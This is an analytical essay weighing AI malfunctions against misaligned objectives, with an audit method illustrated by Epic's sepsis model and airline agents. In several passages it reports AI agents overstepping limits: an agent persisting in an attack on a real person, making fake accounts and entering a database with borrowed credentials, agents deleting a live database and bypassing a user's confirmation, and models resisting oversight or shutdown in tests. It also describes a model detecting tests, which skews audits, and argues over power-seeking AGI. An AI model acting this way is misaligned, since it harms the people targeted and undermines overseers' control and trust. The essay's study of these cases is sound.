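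*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety, even though grantmakers fund work under that name. Estimates of the field's size therefore vary widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, which it gives as 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, more than 140 times the number in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. Chinese output grew by 365% over the same period, against 66% for American output, so studies of American institutions describe a shrinking share of the field.

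An earlier map of the field, CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It described robustness as concerned with the quality and reliability of results, and reward learning as a way to reduce the difference between intended and actual outcomes. On that view, AI safety includes malfunction, so critics would have to limit the charge of neglect to the study of systems in real use.

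Responsible AI usually refers to work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability in the systems people already use. Raji and colleagues found the functionality assumption there too, although the field seems the obvious place to study a case like MIDAS. In Strauss and colleagues' data, research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities and focuses on unjustified errors that vary by race, gender, income and similar traits. Such research can detect a malfunction that harms one group more than others, but it could miss one that harms every group equally.

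## Whether the mismatch is a mistake

Alignment research in the narrow sense concentrates on wrong objectives, although malfunctions account for more of the recorded incidents. This focus would be a mistake if every incident mattered equally and only alignment researchers had a reason to fix malfunctions, but its defenders deny both. They also expect better models to make fewer errors, and they doubt that past incidents can be used to predict what stronger systems will do. Critics can at least partly answer each of these arguments, and can add that malfunctions are sometimes catastrophic too.

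### Severity and the break-even ratio

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues for sorting harms by severity "rather than treating all AI risks as equally important". It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, which classes harms as imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A crushing harm kills people or permanently ruins their lives. On this view, research on a rare crushing failure can be worth more than research on many endurable ones.

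How much worse would wrong objectives have to be? The total harm from a kind of failure is the number of cases multiplied by the average harm per case. Wrong objectives therefore do as much harm as malfunctions when

average harm of a wrong objective ÷ average harm of a malfunction = number of malfunctions ÷ number of wrong objectives

Under the MIT labels, there are 253 malfunctions and at most 8 wrong objectives, so the average wrong objective would have to do about 32 times as much harm as the average malfunction for the two categories to do equal harm in total. At the more plausible ratio of three to one, it would have to do only three times as much. A bad target in a product as widely used as the health score could easily do that much more harm than a typical malfunction.

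Nobody can yet check whether real cases reach either figure. The MIT tracker rates the severity of each incident for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. But *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings as ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a five-level scale for the same ten kinds of harm in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For physical harm, level three means 1 to 99 casualties, level four goes up to a million deaths, and level five covers anything beyond that. One incident at level three and one at level five average to level four, but that average is not a useful measure of how many people died.

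Even exact figures for past harm would mislead if the worst case hadn't happened yet. Suppose that each year brings 3,200 malfunctions and 100 failures from wrong objectives, and that an ordinary failure of either kind costs $100,000. The malfunctions cost $320 million a year and the wrong objectives $10 million. Now add a 1% chance each year that a wrong objective causes a $100 billion disaster. This adds $1 billion a year to the expected cost of wrong objectives, making it about three times that of malfunctions. Yet ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of containing no disaster. Anyone who averaged those disaster-free records would put the cost of a wrong objective at $100,000, when the expected cost is about $10 million.

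In this example, a yearly chance of about 0.3% would be enough for wrong objectives to matter as much as malfunction. No incident database covers enough years to show whether the chance is 0.3% or zero.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare extreme events make up much of the total. Perrier's (2025) *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* analyses how small random changes can push a system over a critical threshold, and when the resulting damage would be heavy-tailed. This kind of analysis shows that such a risk is possible, but not that today's AI systems are near a threshold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* offers a more practical sign of the risk. Incidents per use seem to be falling, while the largest loss that one incident can cause seems to be rising, because people are giving AI more consequential work. Insurers normally manage risk by selling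 many policies, but that stops working when a single loss could exceed everything else they cover.

Malfunctions may also have a worst case that hasn't happened yet, so the severity argument works only if there is some reason to think that the worst case from wrong objectives would be worse.

### Whether wrong objectives have the worse extremes

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how bad they thought the harm would be over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The survey was a Delphi study, meaning that the experts read each other's ratings and reasons between rounds and could change their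 answers.

On average, the experts gave AI misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. With practical safeguards, the estimate fell to 9%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more even with safeguards, including AI that lacks capability or robustness. The panel therefore thought that, with safeguards, misalignment was less than twice as likely as malfunction to cause a catastrophe. These estimates cover each kind of risk as a whole, so they already account for how often it occurs.

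The gap is surprisingly narrow, which counts against the idea that only wrong objectives could be disastrous. It doesn't refute the severity argument, because the top severity level has no upper limit and includes both a $100 billion loss and human extinction.

The percentages deserve little weight. Different experts rated different risks, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues also found more disagreement about misalignment than about risks like cybercrime, which have a track record. The categories also overlap. One expert's example of an AI pursuing its own goal was a coding agent that deleted part of a live database, which sounds much like the Replit malfunction.

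In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect the worst outcomes of a wrong goal to be worse than those of a malfunction. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than humans at virtually every intellectual task. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AGI whose goals differed from its designers' would have a reason to acquire both and to stop people from interfering. A broken benefits system won't resist being switched off, although it may go on making errors for years.

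They consider the objection that a moderate amount of power might serve most goals as well as an extreme amount, and be easier to get. They reply that a vastly superior system could take power easily, and that more resources would always help with an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure". They also consider the objection that an AGI might act on many competing habits instead of pursuing one goal, much as the hot mess hypothesis suggests. They answer that such a system could still plan, and that training selects for useful habits, which may include seeking power.

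The first reply depends heavily on the assumption that AGI would be so superior that human resistance would hardly matter, which nobody can test yet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is "credible given the current state of research".

They also point out that an AGI that reliably does what its operators want will do so for malicious operators too, and they think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. So even if misalignment is the most severe risk, it doesn't follow that all alignment research makes the world safer.

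### Who pays when a system fails

Companies lose customers when their products don't work, so they already spend a lot on making them work. Google DeepMind's safety plan sets mistakes aside partly for this reason. The argument is convincing when customers notice a failure and suffer from it. For example, a programmer whose coding agent deletes a database will complain or switch suppliers.

The people a system harms are often not its customers. Raji and colleagues describe Davone Jackson, whom a tenant-screening tool wrongly flagged as having an arrest record. Jackson lost a chance at low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a small motel room with a nine-year-old daughter. Landlords buy these reports, and a landlord who turns away a good tenant can usually find another, so landlords have little reason to pay more for an accurate report.

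A public agency may save money through its errors. Raji and colleagues cite Indiana, where the governor persisted with a $1.4 billion project to automate welfare although denials of applications rose by 54%. Michigan charged penalties to people whom MIDAS flagged for fraud. Like benefit claimants, criminal suspects have little say in which software agencies use on them. Robert Williams, whom police arrested after a false face match, was not a customer of the company that made the software.

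Hoffmann adds that buyers may not look for errors even when people complain. Arkansas used a formula that cut the care hours of disabled people whose needs hadn't changed. They objected repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the formula's faults until a lawsuit made them inspect it. Hoffmann expects expensive checks, such as testing a system in real conditions before launch, to remain much less common unless the law requires them.

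Professionals who use a system may also have the wrong incentives. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, scores each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. But in some states the police can see the data without a warrant, and doctors who fear losing their licences follow the score closely. According to Hoffmann, some patients with chronic pain now struggle to get medication they need.

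The experts in the Delphi study saw the same division across nearly all the risks. They rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. This division is normal in dangerous industries. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, for example, so they rely on compulsory standards, inspectors and liability law. Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalent protections for AI new or missing.

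The incentive argument therefore fails for many of the cases critics care about most, but it also fails for wrong objectives. Users who tried OpenAI's flattering model before launch liked it, which gave the company a reason to keep the fault. The Arkansas patients needed someone with the power to inspect the formula, not a new discovery in AI safety. Their case is a better argument for regulation than for moving alignment researchers to other work.

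### Better models and wider use

More capable models should make fewer mistakes at a given task, and many do. Unreliable systems account for a falling share of recorded incidents, which is loosely consistent with this, although the number of such incidents has held roughly steady.

Hoffmann concludes from the AI Incident Database that "risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Hoffmann judged this from reading the incidents and did not calculate a correlation. Many of them involve simple, single-purpose systems, and Hoffmann thinks the way people design, test and govern a system is a better guide to its dangers than its power is. We can't tell from the incidents whether a particular chatbot becomes more reliable as its capabilities improve, but they do show that people whose cases are handled by older systems don't benefit from progress at the leading AI companies.

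Some malfunctions would persist even with a better model. Idaho's records would have been just as corrupt if a more sophisticated program had been trained on them, and no amount of computing power will make it possible to tell from a face whether someone is a criminal.

The number of failures also depends on how much people use AI. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per task but gets twenty times as many tasks, total errors double. Hoffmann attributes the recent surge in incidents to wider use. The database had added 279 incidents in 2025 by the time Hoffmann's study came out that October.

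Reliability can make the remaining errors more dangerous, because people stop watching for them. A driver who hasn't touched the wheel for a month may pay less attention than one who has to correct the car every few minutes. American safety investigators call this "automation complacency". In many of the crashes they examined, the driver-assistance system had returned control to the driver less than a second before impact.

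The progress argument is therefore strongest for frontier models doing tasks they already do fairly well. It is weak for old or simple systems, and for any system that people come to trust faster than it improves.

### Failures without a precedent

Incident databases cover systems that already exist. Their records of faulty formulas and invented court cases can neither confirm nor rule out the worry that a future AI could outwit the people overseeing it.

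Critics see this as a weakness of the worry. Raji and colleagues borrow Vinsel's term "wishful worries" for fears that can come true only once the technology works. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write that they "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself". They object especially when talk of hypothetical inventions distracts from how real systems cause harm.

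The critics are right that an empty record is not evidence of danger. If defenders of a threat model can't point to past cases, they need evidence of another kind, such as experiments that test its individual steps. There was a little of this before 2026. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite tests in which models tried to disable oversight or preserve themselves, while warning that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it actually computes. The agent incidents of 2026 supplied a good deal more:

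| Step in the argument for catastrophic misalignment | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A capable AI pursues an aim its designers didn't intend | Fairly strong: Claude Mythos 5 continued an attack in every rerun, despite 16 clarifications that its target was a real person |
| It plans and keeps trying after a setback | Strong: it made fake accounts to put pressure on the target |
| It acquires access or resources as a means to its aim | Some: it used credentials from one computer to enter a company's database |
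| It gains so much power that people can't stop it | None |

The evidence for the early steps comes mainly from one model in hacking exercises, though models from other companies have also overstepped. These agents had the limited aim of finishing an exercise, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply about extreme power relies on open-ended aims. An agent whose aim is to get one piece of data has much less reason to keep gathering resources once it has the data.

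Still, the incidents partly support the novelty argument, because Anthropic's own tests before release had found no misalignment that severe. If careful tests of a model can miss what it will do within months, records of older and weaker systems are an even poorer guide. Agents are now known to pursue forbidden routes competently, but the step from there to a permanent loss of control remains speculative.

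### When malfunctions are catastrophic

The critics can accept that severity matters more than frequency and still object to the present emphasis, because ordinary software with no goals of its own has already caused disasters.

| Case | What went wrong | Result | Specification fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches | A false alarm of nuclear attack | No |
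| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff installed new trading software incorrectly | A loss of more than $460 million | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Software pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading | 346 deaths | Yes |

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The system was supposed to tell launches from everything else and failed to, so this was a malfunction. Nobody was hurt, but the error could have led to nuclear war, and giving it the same weight as a chatbot's wrong answer would be absurd.

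In the days before 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, updated its order-routing software but missed one of eight servers. That morning the system received 212 small orders from customers. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, it responded with millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes, and more than 4 million trades went through. The firm lost more than $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, another of its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, the SEC found, but nobody acted on them. The specification didn't cause the fault, because the new software never ran on the missed server.

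In the terms used here, the 737 MAX crashes involved a malfunction that the target allowed. The specification was at fault, though its objective of preventing a stall was sound. Boeing added software that lowered the aircraft's nose when its angle became too steep. On both flights that crashed, a sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its design allowed. The requirements let the software act on a single sensor, so one false reading was enough to start the sequence.

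Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for much of what Boeing did. The company told regulators that the software had already worked in a military tanker, and it didn't tell pilots about key differences in the new version. The case is a problem for the view that ordinary safety engineering will keep severe mistakes rare, because aviation is among the most closely regulated industries in the world and its safeguards still failed twice in five months.

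*Unsafe at Any AUC* mainly argues that a high score for one component can't establish that the whole system is safe: "Accidents can occur even when no components have individually failed." AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and the title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised carmakers for treating crashes as the fault of individual drivers. At Chernobyl, the paper argues, the parts worked as the designers had imagined but interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. Officials had also delayed a safety test far into the night so that nearby factories could meet their production quotas, which left the late shift with a hazard it didn't recognise.

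This argument differs from the complaint that alignment neglects malfunction, because Kroll and colleagues group work on robustness with work on alignment, as attempts to improve a component. They would expect even a model that never malfunctioned to be involved in disasters if the company around it was rushing or its managers refused to hear bad news. Their account of how disasters happen is persuasive. But they chose cases that had ended in disaster, and plenty of organisations rush their staff and ignore warnings without having one. The cases therefore can't show how much these habits raise the risk, or whether a safety researcher would do more good by studying organisations than by studying models.

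Defenders of alignment research can fairly reply that people stopped or overruled each of the three systems in the table. Knight's staff halted the orders, regulators grounded the aircraft, and Petrov disbelieved the computer. None of the systems resisted, whereas a capable agent with the wrong objective might. That makes malfunctions easier to stop, but people sometimes stop them too late. The second 737 MAX crashed after investigators had begun looking into the first crash, and nobody could have recalled a nuclear missile.

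Malfunctions can also spread more widely than they used to. In July 2024, a faulty update to one company's security software disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. If thousands of organisations come to depend on the same few AI models, one fault could affect them all at once. One expert in the Delphi study warned of catastrophe if fragile AI becomes part of national infrastructure or defence systems that have no backup.

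Malfunctions that are both rare and severe are the most likely to be neglected, because alignment researchers tend to leave errors to product engineers, who mostly hear about the errors that customers encounter every day. Both groups may miss a fault that occurs once in ten million uses until it occurs in a high-stakes setting.

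## How to audit whether a system works

A hospital or benefits agency can check its own software before AI researchers agree on priorities. In a functionality-first audit, the auditor tests whether a system can do its task, and whether it does so in real conditions, before examining its fairness, values or goals. At each of the nine steps, the auditor makes a choice and applies a stopping rule. Stopping means keeping the system out of use, or withdrawing it, until someone fixes the problem.

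| Step | What to decide | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and the task | Who will use the output, for which decision, and what result counts as working | Nobody can state the claim in a form that a test could prove false |
| 2. Ask whether the task is possible | Whether the available data could reveal the answer in time | Nothing plausible links the data to the answer |
| 3. Check construct validity | Whether the system's target is close enough to what people care about | The target is a poor stand-in |
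| 4. Test on local data against a simple baseline | Which baseline to use, such as current practice or a short formula | The system doesn't clearly beat it |
| 5. Price false alarms against misses | How many false alarms one catch is worth | No setting gives an acceptable ratio |
| 6. Repeat runs and vary conditions | How many repeats to run and which changes to make | Results vary more than the job can tolerate |
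| 7. Check fallbacks and appeals | Who can catch and reverse an error, and how quickly | Errors do serious harm before anyone can reverse them |
| 8. Compare marketing with results | Which of the seller's claims the buyer is relying on | The results contradict one of them |
| 9. Monitor after release | What to measure, and who has the power to switch the system off | Performance falls below the level set in step 1 |

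The audit starts with questions an auditor can answer from documents, because collecting data on an impossible task is pointless. Software that claims to detect criminality from a face fails at step 2, and the health score that ranked patients by cost fails at step 3. MIDAS would have failed at step 7 at the latest, because many of its fraud findings took effect without any employee reviewing them.

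The buyer should set the stopping rules before seeing any results, and then follow them. According to Raji and colleagues, New York's transit authority went ahead with its face recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%.

### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic Systems released a program that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic's records software serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

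Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its information sheet. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, but a hospital needs alerts about patients whom staff would otherwise treat too late. An auditor should therefore write down the claim that the model provides such alerts.

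The model's target didn't match that claim. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although an alarm is most useful when they don't. This was a wrong objective, and a strict auditor would have stopped at step 3 and asked for a new target.

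Hundreds of hospitals installed the model anyway. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others published a test of it on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, using a definition of sepsis closer to that of federal health agencies. The AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, the results work out as follows:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 |
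| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and sent alerts in 18% of all stays. Alerting on a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model beat chance, but chance is a very low baseline.

A better one comes from Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They built a simple statistical model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, then compared it with Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They also varied which of Epic's scores they included in the evaluation.

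| Scores included | Epic's AUROC | Simple model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The figure for the whole stay is so high because it includes scores from after staff had ordered tests and antibiotics, and those orders already suggest sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues left out every score after the first such order, Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance. Part of the drop came from having less data early in a stay, since the simple model got worse too. But the drop was larger for Epic's model, which never beat the simple one by more than 0.02, so it fails at step 4.

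### What a false alarm costs

An alert is worth sending only if

value of one catch ÷ cost of one false alarm > number of false alarms ÷ number of catches

In the 2021 study, the right-hand side is 6,128 ÷ 843, or about 7. Seven unnecessary bedside checks seem worthwhile to catch one case of a deadly disease, but an alert adds little if doctors are already treating the patient. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. If only those alerts helped, the ratio rises to about 37.

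How often staff respond also matters. Those figures count each stay once. If clinicians re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic disputed the 2021 study, objecting that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, Healthcare Innovation reports. Michigan used a threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the system, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would have missed even more.

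Epic also pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Death rates are better evidence than a measure of how well the model ranks patients, because a model that ranks them poorly could still save lives by prompting staff to look again. A before-and-after comparison at a single centre later found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis once staff used the score for screening. Such comparisons can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at the time, such as new training for nurses.

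### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The first version had therefore done badly at a task that was possible.

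The new version of Epic's sepsis model performs differently from place to place. To catch 60% of cases, one health system would need to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied a neighbour's setting could miss many more patients or get many more alerts than it expected. At that sensitivity, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case occurring within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The first version's performance also varied by location, and Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits that looked at why it varied across nine hospitals.

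The result also depends on what the auditor counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The hospitals ran the model's second version without retraining it, and staff never saw its scores.

| What the auditor judges | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The highest score for each patient | 0.86 |
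| The scores as they arrive, hour by hour | 0.62 |
| The same, with alerts muted for eight hours after each one | 0.53 |

Judging the model by each patient's highest score overstates its accuracy, partly because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner and have less time to trigger a false alarm. Counted hour by hour, the model produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, but Tuttle and colleagues found that an early false alert could then suppress a later true one. Wong and colleagues judged individual predictions and got better results (0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours), perhaps because their hospitals had retrained the model.

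Auditors should test an alarm with the settings that staff will actually use, including any muting. A silent trial like the one in Boston is a good way to do this before the alarm affects anyone's care.

Even an accurate alarm may not help patients, and the best way to find out is a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which a sepsis flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises another, in which an alert for septic shock made almost no difference to early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). The systems differed in too many ways to attribute the first one's success to the pharmacist, but a hospital should at least decide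 who will act on an alert before it buys the alarm.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version, while more than 100 still used the first. Four years after the Michigan results, many buyers either weren't monitoring the first version or weren't acting on what they found.

### Fallbacks and appeals

If the sepsis alarm misses a patient, doctors and nurses may still notice the illness, although they are less likely to if they have come to rely on the alarm. Other systems have no such fallback. Jiao and colleagues call the weapons detector's mistake at the school near Baltimore an ordinary model error that became serious because of the procedure for sending in armed police. An auditor should follow one wrong output through the organisation and note where a person could first stop it.

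An audit should test appeals separately, because an appeals process may exist on paper but not correct anything, as Idaho's Medicaid recipients found. An auditor can submit cases with known errors, then record how many of the errors officials correct and how long claimants would have gone without money or care.

### A software agent

The steps are the same for an AI agent, but the auditor has to judge a series of actions instead of a score. Suppose an airline wants an agent to change bookings and issue refunds. The airline might write down the claim that the agent completes 95% of valid requests and never pays an unauthorised refund. Human staff already do this work, so the task is possible.

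At step 3, the auditor should check the test as well as the agent. A popular simulation of this job, τ-bench, had 50 airline tasks, and researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only the other 26, plus 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files.

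They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Group | How they measured it | What they found |
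|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent behave the same way each time? | Compared results, actions and costs over the five runs | Modest at best in every model |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Divided accuracy after the change by accuracy before | Most models handled faults and new formats, but many stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability: does it know when it is likely to fail? | Asked the agent how confident it was, then checked | Confidence matched success rates better in recent models, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their failures from their successes |
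| Safety: how often does it break a rule, and how badly? | Had a language model review the logs | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

For a task that the agent completes in a share p of its attempts, the consistency of the outcome is

(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Like error-incoherence, it separates erratic failure from predictable failure. Imagine two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and scores 1. The other completes every task in three attempts out of five and scores 0.04. The airline could use the first agent by sending the remaining 40% of requests to staff, but with the second it would never know which customers to protect.

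Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These results cover two benchmarks, each with one software setup, and no models released since mid-2026. They are a reason to test the next agent for consistency, but they can't show that it will be inconsistent.

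They also argue that capable agents still need a separate test of reliability, because two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. An agent that never fails would not need the test, since it is perfectly consistent, but agents have not reached that point.

The airline's standard should depend on how much the agent does alone. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be useful if an employee approves each refund, but unacceptable if nobody does. The approval step also has to work. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the user's confirmation and made a purchase.

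### How small errors add up

A small error rate is much more serious in a long task. If an agent must get n independent steps right, and each succeeds with probability p, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

By this formula, an agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps should hardly ever finish a long job. Yet agents now regularly complete software work that would take a person a day. One reason is that they can run their code, see that it fails and try again. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to

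(1 − p)(1 − r)

With a success rate of 99% per step, repairing nine errors in ten raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

An auditor should therefore measure how often the agent recovers from errors, as well as how often it makes them. Some steps, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can't be undone, and those need either a much lower error rate or a person's approval. Errors aren't independent either, because an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. The formula is useful for a first estimate, but the audit should also test the agent on complete tasks of realistic length.

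### Audits that check only for bias

An audit of hiring software that compares only selection rates can pass a program that cannot predict who will do the job well. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and 30% of each group would do it well. A program that picks a tenth of each group by lottery selects 60 men and 40 women. It passes the four-fifths rule because its selection rates are identical, but only about 30% of the people it picks will be good at the job, the same share as among all applicants.

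To check validity, the auditor has to compare scores with later job performance. This is harder than counting selections, because employers never see how rejected candidates would have done. The employer could hire a few people regardless of their scores, hide the scores from their managers, and see whether high scorers do better. If they don't, the audit can stop at step 4.

American discrimination law offers a precedent for checking first whether a system works. Raji and colleagues explain that under the rules on disparate impact, a tool must predict the desired outcome adequately before a court considers whether it discriminates too much.

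Wong and colleagues checked the second version of the sepsis model for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major ones beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. This check is useful, but the alarm could pass it and still overwhelm a ward with false alerts. A test of function can't replace a bias audit either, since the health score predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients but was still biased.

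### What a pass can't establish

An audit can pass a system that performs well on the wrong target. Singh, who helped run the 2021 study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The first model did fairly well by Epic's definition. Step 3 is supposed to catch this, but the auditor has to know what patients or claimants need, which may not be in a seller's documents. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

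A capable model may also detect a test. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 out of 100 audit runs and breaks no rules in those runs, but breaks a rule in 2 of the other 10. The audit would find a violation rate of 2%, but the rate in ordinary work could be 20%.

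Auditors can report runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test separately from the rest, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down, so real cases are better evidence. A hospital can run a sepsis score on real patients without showing clinicians the results. An agent is harder to test this way because each step depends on the previous one having taken effect. An airline could instead start its agent on small refunds, with staff approving each one, and compare the agent's behavior there with its behavior in the audit.

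Most audits cannot detect rare faults. If a system completes n trials without a failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a fault that occurs more than once in ten million uses, with the same confidence, would therefore take about 30 million trials without a failure. For systems that could do great damage, limiting what they can do is more dependable than relying on a good test score.

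### Who can demand proof

The buyer is in the best position to ask whether a system works, because it can refuse to sign until the seller agrees to a local trial and a right to cancel. But many buyers never ask, and the people a system harms often have no contract with the buyer or the seller, so they need regulators or courts.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. It can also act against practices that cause substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. When Raji and colleagues described these powers in 2022, the Commission couldn't use them to fine a company directly, but it often reached settlements that allowed fines for later violations. State attorneys general can use similar laws.

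An injured person can sue a manufacturer under product liability law without having bought the product. This could help people like Davone Jackson, who lost housing over a false arrest record. But as of 2022, no product liability verdict had been based on defective software, partly because courts doubted that software counts as a product. Raji and colleagues see more promise in the "malfunction doctrine", which allows circumstantial evidence of a defect when a product fails to do its obvious job. People suing a state agency can also argue that a system that doesn't work has no sound basis for its decisions, which makes them arbitrary and so a violation of due process.

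Medical and European rules put more of the burden on the seller. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required quality management for high-risk systems, in addition to the performance checks mentioned earlier. Neither set of rules removes the need for local tests, given how much the sepsis model's results varied between hospitals.

Developers also want clearer instructions. Gao and colleagues combined interviews with a survey of 86 practitioners and found that people who build software on existing AI models generally knew about the risks, but their checks were often inadequate when they chose a model at the start of a project. Their main complaint was a lack of concrete guidance.

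In 2026, Underwriters Laboratories issued UL 3115, an outline for investigating the safety of AI products. According to Gao and colleagues, it applies to physical products such as medical devices and to purely digital ones such as customer-service chatbots. It covers robustness, privacy, bias and transparency, and companies are meant to use it alongside the existing standards for each kind of product. Because the outline is general, a hospital still has to decide for itself how many false alarms to accept for each case of sepsis caught.

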